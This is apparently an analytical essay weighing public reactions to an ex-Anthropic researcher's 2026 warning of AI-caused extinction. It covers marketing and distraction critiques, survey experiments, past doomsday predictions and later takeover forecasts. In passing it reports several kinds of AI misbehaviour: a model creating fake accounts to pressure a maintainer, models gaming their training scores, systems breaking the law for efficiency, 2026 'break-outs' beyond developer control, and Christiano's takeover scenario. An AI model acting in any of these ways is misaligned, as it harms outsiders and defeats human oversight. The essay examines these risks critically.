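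*La amenaza del fin del mundo en 2030* (2026), by Andrés Óliver Ucrós y Licht on the Colombian site Las2orillas, calls the threat a smokescreen and argues that the big AI owners profit from regulation by proposing safety controls too expensive for small independent competitors. The Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez alleges the opposite motive. According to the summary of *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles* (2026), the elite that controls AI stirs up fear of the apocalypse so that governments will let it act without regulation. Each could be right about a different company. But if the same warnings can be read as a plea for costly rules or for no rules, we can learn little about the motive from the warnings alone.

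Ucrós y Licht's suspicion fits some proposed rules better than others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how California's governor vetoed a catastrophic-risk bill focused on the largest models, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. Such a bill costs the largest companies most. The suspicion fits Coxon's idea of a pacing agreement better, because if today's leading laboratories all slowed down together, they might keep their lead for as long as the agreement lasted. It doesn't fit the temporary ban on improving models that he also mentioned, since investors are paying these companies for better models.

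A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to get a second opinion from someone without that motive, as you might if a roofer told you that your roof was about to fall in. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The question included disempowerment, so the answers support a general worry better than a forecast of death by 2030. Academics may also enjoy working in a field that everyone thinks is momentous, but they have much less to gain than a company selling AI.

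The worry is also older than the companies. The AI researcher David Krueger testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that these concerns "go back decades" and that the story that they are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false". He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Alexander adds that the company leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. That is good evidence that they are sincere, but it also reflects a little badly on them, because they founded the companies despite their own warnings.

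Coxon's incentives differed from his employer's. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he probably wasn't trying to advertise the company. He still owns OpenAI equity, so he would gain if his warning made AI companies look more valuable and would probably lose if governments stopped them from improving their models. He did gain attention, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) suggests he sought it, pointing to his Wall Street Journal exclusive. A sceptic could reasonably suspect him of exaggerating the danger to get a hearing, but that wouldn't mean he was trying to sell AI.

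The other insiders' statements also weaken the marketing theory. Talk of enormous power might impress a buyer, but businesses want software that does what it's told, and Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The general public has not been won over either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after the thread, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

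The media scholar Michael Serazio makes a more careful claim, which the points above don't refute. The headline of *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) allows that the warning may be sincere, and the summary says only that such warnings "can double as" advertising. An investor who hears that a technology could end the world may well decide it is worth owning, whatever the speaker intended. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that extinction talk had caused the rise in investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as extinction talk also increased. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both.

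### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

Tenbarge listed some things people might worry about instead: pollution from AI data centres, disinformation, and "nudification", in which software makes fake nude pictures of real people. Ucrós y Licht named mass unemployment and environmental damage. In the newsletter essay *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (2026), SE Gyges was more worried about the companies than their products. Gyges feared cheap mass surveillance, the power that comes with a trillion dollars, and talk of an arms race with China, which could profit anyone selling to the military. In Mexico, the summary of Espino's *El discurso de la IA* (2026) accused Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman of wanting to be prophets of AI's future while avoiding responsibility for what their companies do now.

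The complaint that extinction warnings distract from present risks is older than Coxon's thread. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in which the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in the subtitle of *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), writing that a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies "has made the situation worse".

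In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (2026), Alex Shultz wrote that two stories from the week of Coxon's thread were "swallowed up". The Intercept had reported on the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, and The American Prospect had reported that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Shultz blamed both Coxon and a breakthrough in mathematics.

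Whether it matters that one story displaced another depends on how likely extinction is. Ucrós y Licht conceded that there might be a chance of extinction, below 10%, but in practice treated the warning as only a tactic. Even a 5% chance that everyone dies would justify front-page coverage. Calling the subject a distraction assumes that the risk is tiny, which is the point in dispute.

According to the distraction argument, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, extinction talk draws attention away from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helping companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues found most of these effects poorly supported. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk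 but signed several on present problems such as deepfakes. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted to publicise the dangers. But the evidence Swoboda and colleagues use is mostly from 2023 and 2024, and co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development.

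The best direct evidence comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how big their impact would be.

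The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance. The P values in brackets are adjusted for this, and by convention only those below 0.05 count as significant.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
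| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If extinction talk distracted people, the figures in the lower three rows should be negative. Only one is negative, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the headlines made people more worried about immediate harm. Whichever headlines they had read, people also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The researchers are hard to accuse of wanting this result, since Hoes announced it with a reference to "sci-fi doom", which the forum post *Worries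 About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* complained about.

Still, the five headlines raised concern about existential harm by only about a quarter of a point, so there was little new fear to displace other concerns. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) tested a much longer exposure. It surveyed a Harvard audience before and after an event where Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction, followed by a conversation of about 35 minutes. A tougher test of distraction would ask people about jobs or surveillance before and after a similar event.

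The September 2026 polls come closer to that, because much of the country had heard Coxon's warning by then. In August, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* had reported that the main fear was losing jobs to AI. Ten days after the thread, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative and were still concerned about jobs. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, against 33% for autonomous agents. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Polls can't show what people would have thought if Coxon had kept quiet, but the old worries didn't go away.

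None of this settles Shultz's complaint, which was about news coverage. A person can rate two dangers at nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the Zurich result, which it says leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". The evidence so far goes against the claim that extinction talk makes ordinary people care less about present harms, but whether it takes up editors' and officials' time is still largely untested.

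Present and future dangers can also require the same rules. Gyges wants people to supervise AI as closely as they do airlines, banks and power plants, and somebody worried about extinction would want that too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can make a later catastrophe more likely. Experts also don't divide neatly into two groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose three main concerns for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralised power with 23.5%, disinformation with 22.1% and dangerous capabilities with 21.6%.

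The overlap is only partial. Cleaning biased material out of training data may not reduce the risk of extinction, as Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge. Gyges proposes warrants and encrypted messaging as remedies for surveillance, but neither would slow a race to superintelligence. A ban on improving models would leave today's data centres running and polluting.

### A few months at Anthropic

Relying on a post by the technology critic Ed Zitron, Tenbarge wrote that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for "about six weeks (or at most a few months)". Shultz thought it was a few months and found it hard to tell how much Coxon knew about the company. He also pointed out that Coxon had wrongly claimed in an interview that nothing ever leaks from Anthropic, an error the editors had corrected in a note.

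Marcus thinks the extinction forecast is absurd, but he defended Coxon. He complained of "lies" about Coxon's time at Anthropic, which he thought might come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and he considered it silly to call someone with over two years on a technical team at OpenAI an entry-level employee. In Marcus's view, Coxon's roughly three years at the two companies qualified him to describe what people there commonly think, but some of his other claims were outside his expertise.

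Colleagues have backed Coxon's account of what people at the companies believe, so his short stay at Anthropic seems mainly to weaken his testimony about that company's conduct. It matters less for his accusations against OpenAI, where he had spent most of his career. Even ten years at Anthropic wouldn't have settled whether superintelligence would kill us.

The objection is also hard to reconcile with the marketing theory. Tenbarge's introduction makes both arguments, but the less of an insider Coxon was, the less sense it makes to treat his thread as part of the industry's sales campaign.

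### No receipts, no remedy

Emily Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, called Coxon's thread vague and unproven in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026). Coxon named no project to shut down and no leader who should resign, proposed no legislation, and published no emails showing managers ignoring a danger. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without evidence of specific negligence. Forlini feared that he would create more anxiety than change. A friend of hers who reports on the arts had already asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Tenbarge described a flood of messages from anxious readers.

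The demand for proof is fair for part of what Coxon wrote. Anyone who says two named companies are not "acting responsibly" should be ready to say what they did. But his main charge was that they entered the race at all, which they did openly, so he didn't need leaked emails to support it. Leaked emails would have been more useful for his claim that executives express fear in private, since readers have only his word for that and the word of the colleagues who backed him.

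The thread did lack a remedy, although elsewhere Coxon suggested a pacing agreement and a temporary ban. A warning can be true without a remedy, but Forlini was questioning its usefulness, and on that she was largely right. "Slow down" leaves a legislator to work out who must slow down, by how much, and how anyone would check.

Her prediction of anxiety without change is harder to judge. Three weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Many of these people may have held such views before they heard of Coxon, but most wanted specific changes.

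## What does "El fin del mundo… otra vez" mock?

The title, "The end of the world… again", mocks repeated predictions of the world's end. No copy of the column has been found, so its author, date and argument are unknown. It may be an ironic countdown to a doomsday before 2030, but this is unconfirmed.

The title could mock the people who predict doom, the companies that employ them, the newspapers that print their predictions or the readers who get frightened every time. An Argentine column with almost the same title, Perfil's *El fin del mundo, otra vez* (2026), published on 14 September, mocks the AI industry. According to its summary, the industry announces the apocalypse once a month and only some of the announcements go viral. The Colombian column may have a different target.

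### The warning in El Espectador

El Espectador first covered Coxon's warning as news, in a report from the news agency AFP on 12 September, *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial aniquilar a la humanidad?* (2026) ("Can artificial intelligence annihilate humanity?"). According to the summary under the headline, a former Anthropic engineer had resigned, appeared on three American television networks and said that AI "podría matarnos antes de 2030" (could kill us before 2030). The summary then raised the question of whether this was exaggeration or a real alarm. The wording keeps Coxon's "could", but "before 2030" is slightly narrower than "by the end of the decade", which some people would take to include 2030.

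Later pieces in El Espectador set the warning alongside other predictions of the end of the world. On 25 September, the columnist Arturo Guerrero remarked in *Cuando todo no sea nada* (2026) ("When everything is nothing") that warnings of the end of the world had multiplied. Two weeks later, Drezner (2026) wrote in *Nostradamus, el profeta que nunca se equivocaba* ("Nostradamus, the prophet who was never wrong") that all the recent talk about the end of the world had led some readers to recall that the sixteenth-century French astrologer had already foretold it.

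The paper also published the accusation that the warnings are marketing. The Mexican novelist Jorge Volpi made it in an interview by Tsanis (2026), *Las alertas sobre la IA esconden un interés comercial de sus creadores* ("The warnings about AI hide a commercial interest of their creators"). Volpi had a commercial interest too, since he was discussing his new novel, *La república*, about a society that depends completely on AI.

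### A countdown needs a date

Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing something that might happen at any time before then, or not at all, so anyone who wants to count down to it has to choose a day.

If the countdown ends on 1 January 2030, it has 1,188 days to run from 1 October 2026. The three years to 1 October 2029 contain 1,096 days, because 2028 is a leap year, and the last three months of 2029 add 92. A countdown starting on 31 October 2026 would have 1,158 days left. Counting 2030 as the decade's last year adds 365 days to either total. These exact-looking totals depend on when the decade ends, which Coxon never specified.

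Other writers in the region also changed the timing. Three days after the AFP report, Ucrós y Licht's headline referred to the threat of the end of the world "en 2030" (in 2030), which, taken literally, excludes the earlier years covered by "before 2030". In the Colombian business daily La República, Zuleta (2026), in *¿El fin de qué?* ("The end of what?"), called the warning a "profecía" (prophecy) of our "posible" (possible) extinction and asked whether what would end was humanity, certain ways of working and living, or our ability to think for ourselves. Only the first is likely to end on a particular day. In Uruguay, Stillo Mello (2026), in *El apocalipsis antes de la IA y las gramáticas de la extinción* ("The apocalypse before AI and the grammars of extinction"), introduced Coxon through his accusation against OpenAI and Anthropic, which is closer to the thread's main point.

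A doomsday prediction with a specific date happened to fall due that autumn. Farrés (2026) recounts in *La ciencia puso fecha al 'fin del mundo' hace 66 años* that in 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures. The population on this curve roughly doubled each time the number of years left halved, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Euronews published *¿Se acabará el mundo este viernes 13?* (2026) ("Will the world end this Friday the 13th?") the day before the predicted date. By then, as Farrés notes, falling birth rates had long since taken the population off the curve.

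### What the joke gains and loses

If a prophet says the world will certainly end on Friday and everyone is alive on Saturday, the prophet was wrong. Coxon's warning is harder to check. A reader might think the chance of extinction by the end of 2029 is either 10% or 0.1%, and find the two figures equally believable. If everyone survives, the reader's confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was very likely under both.

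Coxon's warning is a fair target for satire. He gave no probability, and "could" is compatible with everyone being alive in 2030. A countdown makes readers ask what would show that he was wrong, and his thread gives no good way to test the extinction claim. His predictions about hacking and about AI systems gaining power are easier to check, and people can do so well before the decade ends.

A countdown also shows how soon 2030 is. Its 1,188 days are less time than many people spend at university, although "the end of the decade" sounds remote. A reader who laughs at the number may still wonder why someone who believed it would keep going to the office. Coxon asked his colleagues much the same question.

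But the joke implies that survival would refute the warning, and that the danger ends when the countdown reaches zero. If companies are still building more capable systems on 1 January 2030 and still don't know how to control them, the risk will be at least as high on 2 January. The risk also probably isn't spread evenly over the days, which a daily countdown can't show.

Irony also lets a writer avoid committing to a view. A narrator who solemnly counts the days is only pretending to believe in the date. The writer may think that extinction is impossible, that it is unlikely, or just that people who name dates are ridiculous. Readers can enjoy the joke without knowing which, and the writer doesn't have to defend any of these views.

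### The editorial says no

El Espectador's editors did take a position in their 20 September editorial, *No, la IA no nos va a aniquilar, pero hay otros riesgos* (2026) ("No, AI is not going to annihilate us, but there are other risks"). According to its summary, if we keep building opaque systems that can act without supervision, a malicious actor can do a great deal of harm, and the solution is fast and effective regulation.

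The headline contradicts Coxon less than it seems to. He said that AI could kill everyone, and the editors replied that it isn't going to. If the risk were 10%, Coxon would be right, and the editors' prediction would still have a 90% chance of coming true. To fully contradict him, they would have to say that the risk is negligible, and their "No" suggests that they think so. They would need an argument about future systems to support that view, because pointing to other risks doesn't make this one smaller.

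The editors also agree with Coxon more than the headline suggests. The word "opaque" is close to his complaint about training a superintelligence that nobody properly understands, and both want somebody to restrain the companies. But in the summary, the harm comes from a malicious person using the system, while Coxon was worried about the system itself.

The break-outs of 2026 are a reason not to draw that line too firmly. Opaque systems acting without supervision had already harmed outsiders with no malicious actor involved, and rules aimed only at malicious users would have missed those cases. The damage was very far from extinction, so the editors could still be right about annihilation.

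In the editorial, the editors reject a prediction and propose regulation, so a reader can ask for their evidence and check whether the regulation would work. The satirical title expresses weariness at hearing the same announcement again. Someone could share that weariness and still think Coxon was right.

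## Do failed doomsday predictions count against this one?

El Espectador and the Argentine newspaper Perfil ran columns with almost the same title, "The end of the world, again". The word "again" implies that because people have predicted the end of the world many times and always been wrong, this prediction will be wrong too. Donadío (2026), in *El apocalipsis de nunca acabar* ("The never-ending apocalypse"), made a similar point on 19 September in another Argentine daily, La Nación. He wrote that a hundred years ago people took anyone carrying a sign that said "The end is near" for a madman, but now they listen respectfully and newspapers put the message in their headlines. He called AI the apocalyptic danger "of this week".

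People often expect past failures to repeat, and they are usually right. A friend who has quit smoking and relapsed five times will probably relapse again. But that inference works because all five attempts involved the same person and the same habit. Whether failed doomsday predictions count against the AI warning depends on how much they have in common with it.

### Three deadlines that passed

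William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, read the 2,300 days mentioned in a verse of the Book of Daniel as years and concluded that Christ would return before 21 March 1844. When that date passed, he moved the prediction to 18 April, and when that passed too, his follower Samuel Snow predicted 22 October. Tens of thousands of Americans believed them, so crowds were listening respectfully to such signs well before Donadío's hundred years. After what became known as the Great Disappointment, some believers decided that Christ had returned on the right day, but invisibly. No outcome could have refuted a prediction that people were willing to reinterpret in that way.

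The 2012 doomsday scare came from the ancient Maya calendar, which counted days in units of 144,000. Thirteen of these units, about 5,125 years, ended on 21 December 2012, and books, websites and a Hollywood film treated this as a Maya prophecy of the end of the world. The Maya had made no such prophecy, and an inscription at Palenque in Mexico refers to an anniversary in the year 4772. The end of a calendar cycle gave no more reason to fear disaster than the end of an ordinary year does.

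The year 2000 computer bug was real. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a program might treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the alarm had been a hoax. But in Sheffield, England, more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome because a hospital computer with the bug had miscalculated their ages.

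Sceptics point out that Italy and some other countries did far fewer repairs and had about as little trouble. That suggests some of the money was wasted, although those countries also used software that people elsewhere had repaired. Nobody knows what would have happened that January without the repairs, so the quiet night doesn't show that the warning was false. Miller's deadline passed because he misread Daniel, whereas the computer deadline passed quietly at least partly because people had believed the warning.

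### Which past cases are similar?

Much of this argument depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. Coxon's warning has no real chance of being right if it belongs with religious prophecies, but the record is mixed for technical warnings, in which people who work on something explain how it might fail. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in its booster rockets from working. The seals failed, and all seven people aboard died.

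Technical warnings about the end of the world are rarer, but there have been some. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) describes the fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might destroy the Earth. That fear led to a detailed report on whether the collisions might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, make a black hole, or produce a "strangelet", a particle that turns ordinary matter into more of itself.

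Physicists rebutted the collider warning with evidence about collisions, which was a better answer than saying that people have always feared the end of the world. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays cause far more energetic collisions than any collider, and that the Earth and the Moon had survived them for about 4.5 billion years. There is no comparable evidence about superintelligence, because nothing in nature has been producing it for billions of years.

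Near misses are a separate case. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Nobody had predicted that the world would end that night, so the incident isn't a failed prediction. If anything, it is a reason to take warnings of catastrophe more seriously, just as repeated near-crashes at a junction show that the junction is dangerous. The AI break-outs of 2026 are near misses to some extent, since developers lost control of their systems and the harm was limited, but they came nowhere near killing everyone.

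Stillo Mello, writing in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria, compares AI with earlier technologies. Critics accused printing of spreading heresy and railways of harming the body at "unnatural" speeds, and people called the car the "devil's carriage" before they saw it as progress. She describes a cycle in which people first marvel at a technology, then talk about it as an existential threat, and finally regulate it and live with it. She says AI is culturally at the second stage.

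This is a better comparison than Miller, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is. Hardly anyone thought printing or railways would kill everybody, so those technologies passed a much easier test. After eighty years, nuclear weapons still haven't become a dull tool that people live with comfortably. Some old fears were also justified, since cars kill more than a million people a year and would kill more without brakes, licences and seat belts. Stillo Mello describes how the fear develops, not the machines themselves, and her third stage includes regulation, so the cycle doesn't imply that AI will become safe by itself.

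Coxon's warning is closest to the technical kind, because he worked on the systems and named self-improvement as the route to disaster. It also resembles prophecy, because nobody can inspect a superintelligence yet and much of his evidence was what insiders believe. In his Perfil column, Augusto Salvatto recalls that "apocalypse" is Greek for revelation. Anyone who announces one is claiming to see something the rest of us can't, so the announcement is primarily a claim to higher status and only secondarily a prediction. This fits Coxon's report that executives express fear in private. It fits the published tests of AI systems less well, because anyone can read and dispute them.

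### Who would record a correct forecast?

In *So, what's the beef with AI?*, the Brazilian science writer Carlos Orsi (2026) recalls a joke that eighteenth-century doctors were lucky because the disease that killed a patient was always the last one, so they could take credit for curing all the others. He writes that people who dismiss doomsday predictions are in a similar position, because "they'll be wrong exactly once", and nobody will be left to point out the mistake.

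So a list of doomsday predictions, compiled by people who are alive, will contain only failures, whether the world has been very safe or very lucky. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence has been filtered by what had to be true for anyone to be there to see it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the distortion might be. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some period, and that humanity has probability Q of surviving it if it does. For people who are still around afterwards, the probability that it happened is

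PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of a volcanic eruption as large as the one at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. They thought the Toba eruption might have reduced the human population to around 1,000, though other researchers dispute that. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one, the formula gives 0.05 divided by 0.55, or about 9%. Survivors who took that as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q, the chance of survival, approaches zero. They conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

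The philosopher Teruji Thomas has a good reply to the worry that this makes the track record worthless. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have lived to see different evidence. He imagines a Martian watching the Earth from a safe distance. If thousands of generations pass on Earth without a fatal eruption, the Martian should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. An Earthling who knows the same history should conclude the same, even though only the Martian could have lived to see a fatal eruption.

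Thomas also explains what is wrong with the factor of 5.5. If eruptions were common and deadly, survivors would find fewer of them in their past than the true rate implies. But long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. In his model the two effects cancel out, so the historical frequency is a reasonable guide to the true rate.

Thomas seems to be right, so Orsi's joke isn't a reason to dismiss the track record. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely kill everyone, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, because computers didn't exist for nearly all of that time. Ćirković and colleagues also concentrate on natural hazards, and say that deep history generally provides little evidence about the hazards people create.

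The failed prophecies add almost nothing to this evidence. If Miller had never preached, humanity would still have survived 1844, and we would know just as much about what can kill it.

### How much would surviving to 2030 show?

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030 and that it has no chance of doing so. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. Out of 200 possible worlds, 100 would be risky and 100 safe. By 2030, everyone would be dead in 10 of the risky worlds, leaving 90 risky worlds and 100 safe ones. A reader who is still alive would be in one of those 190, so the chance that the risky view was right would be 90 out of 190, or about 47%.

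A fall from 50% to 47% is very small for an event that many people would think settles the argument. The fall would be much larger if the forecast had been bolder, or if many of the same forecaster's deadlines had already passed. The table starts from equal odds each time, treats the deadlines as independent tests of one forecaster, and compares that forecaster with a rival who always says there is no risk.

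| Forecast chance of extinction at each deadline | Confidence after one survived deadline | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | just under 50% | 49% | 47% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Miller is in the bottom row, where one day without the predicted event is enough to discredit the forecast. Coxon gave no probability, so nobody can say which row he belongs in.

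The table follows Thomas in counting survival as evidence. Someone who fully accepted the anthropic shadow argument would leave every figure at 50%, because anyone who checks the result must be alive. For a single forecast of 10%, the two approaches differ by three percentage points.

### When false alarms should count

The table also supports part of the argument from "again". A forecaster whose predictions have failed ten times deserves less trust than one whose predictions have never failed, and a confident forecaster loses trust quickly. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever somebody makes toast, it is reasonable to stop running out of the building, because the alarm has become poor evidence of a fire, though it still isn't evidence that there is no fire.

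Failed predictions count against a new warning only if they came from the same source, or at least from the same way of reaching conclusions, and if their deadlines have passed. Miller's arithmetic is no evidence about an AI researcher's judgement. Most of the monthly apocalypses that Perfil mocks repeat a warning that hasn't yet expired, so they don't amount to twelve failures a year. A weather forecaster who says every day from Monday to Friday that there will be a storm on Saturday hasn't been wrong five times by Friday night. Salvatto also uses a weather comparison, complaining that Coxon and Hubinger wrote about extinction as calmly as someone saying that it will rain tomorrow.

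Repetition doesn't make the warning stronger either. The long history of failed prophecies shows that sincere belief in the end of the world is very poor evidence for it. Miller and his followers were sincere. This is a problem for Coxon's thread, which was largely testimony about what his colleagues sincerely believe. Their confirming it doesn't distinguish them from a religious congregation. A warning like his needs other evidence, such as measurements of what the systems can do, or predictions that could be proved wrong before the predicted extinction.

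Despite his joke, Orsi thinks extinction is "quite unlikely". He complains that people who have heard too many absurd predictions may stop worrying about anything short of extinction. He mentions AI systems that break the law because it is the efficient way to solve a problem, and tools that make incompetent criminals competent. Donadío ends similarly, citing a post by Gary Marcus that called it absurd to say that humans will be extinct in five years and equally absurd to say that everything will be fine. Donadío concludes that the apocalypse is suspended for a while.

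### What forecasters said in November 2026

Like Miller, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, publishes dates and keeps changing them. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario that many readers took as a prediction for that year. According to a later note, 2027 had been the single most likely year, and the group's medians (the dates by which it thought the odds were even) were somewhat later.

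The forecasts then moved closer. In April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated programmer forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, shortened them sharply and made two main claims:

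- A "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive at some point in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- There is a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

The first forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The group used that estimate to calculate that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have.

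Miller moved his date later after the old one had failed, whereas Lifland and colleagues moved theirs earlier before it had arrived, citing a measurement. People should revise their forecasts in response to evidence. But less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%. A model whose August forecast was so far off may be wrong again, and Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary. One of their simpler methods, which extrapolates the speed-up that staff report from using AI, gives mid-2028 instead.

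These are forecasts of capability, so they could all come true without anybody dying. Lifland and colleagues still think the danger is great, because companies are "not on track" to align such a system. The advantage of their forecast is that it can fail before the end of the decade. If 2028 begins with no superhuman researcher and there has been no slowdown, readers should trust the group less.

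Paul Christiano's forecast is closer to Coxon's. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began on 9 November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

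He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover or soon after, but he also discussed one that people survive. His 50% estimate was for takeover, not extinction, so it can't be compared directly with Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for the death of all humans within ten years. The deadline for his estimate, November 2029, is almost the same as Coxon's.

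Christiano also gave shorter-term figures, including the one reported in the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), in the 16 November interview *Paul Christiano*, summarises him as giving a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. The two figures are compatible, since a system that could overthrow a government might not do it.

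*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Coxon also cited the British test in which a Claude model made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. He argued that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the scoring. Other researchers can test that claim now. The incident is a kind of evidence that Miller never had, though it doesn't show that a takeover has a 50% chance, and that figure remains Christiano's personal judgement.

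His 50% forecast is also high enough that survival would be evidence against it. If companies continued at full speed until November 2029 without a takeover, someone who had considered his forecast and zero risk equally likely to be right should then give his forecast a 33% chance of being right. But Christiano and the AI Futures Project want governments to slow development down. If governments do that and nothing terrible happens, people will argue about the reason, as they still argue about whether the year 2000 computer problem was a false alarm or was prevented by repairs.
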